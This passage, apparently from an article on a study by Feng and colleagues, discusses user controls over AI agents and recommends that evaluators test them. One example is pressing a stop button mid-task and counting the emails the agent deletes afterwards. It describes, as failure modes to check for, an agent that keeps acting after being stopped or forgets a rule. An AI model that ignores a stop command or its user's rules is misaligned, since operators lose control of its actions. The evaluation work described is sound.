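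The study shows which controls exist, but not whether they help people keep control. A law that required all six could still leave an operator with a log she can't follow and a rule that the agent forgets. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that AI safety institutes and other evaluators check that each control behaves as expected. To test a stop button, an evaluator could give the agent a long job, such as clearing out a large inbox, press the button from a phone halfway through, and count the emails the agent deletes afterwards.
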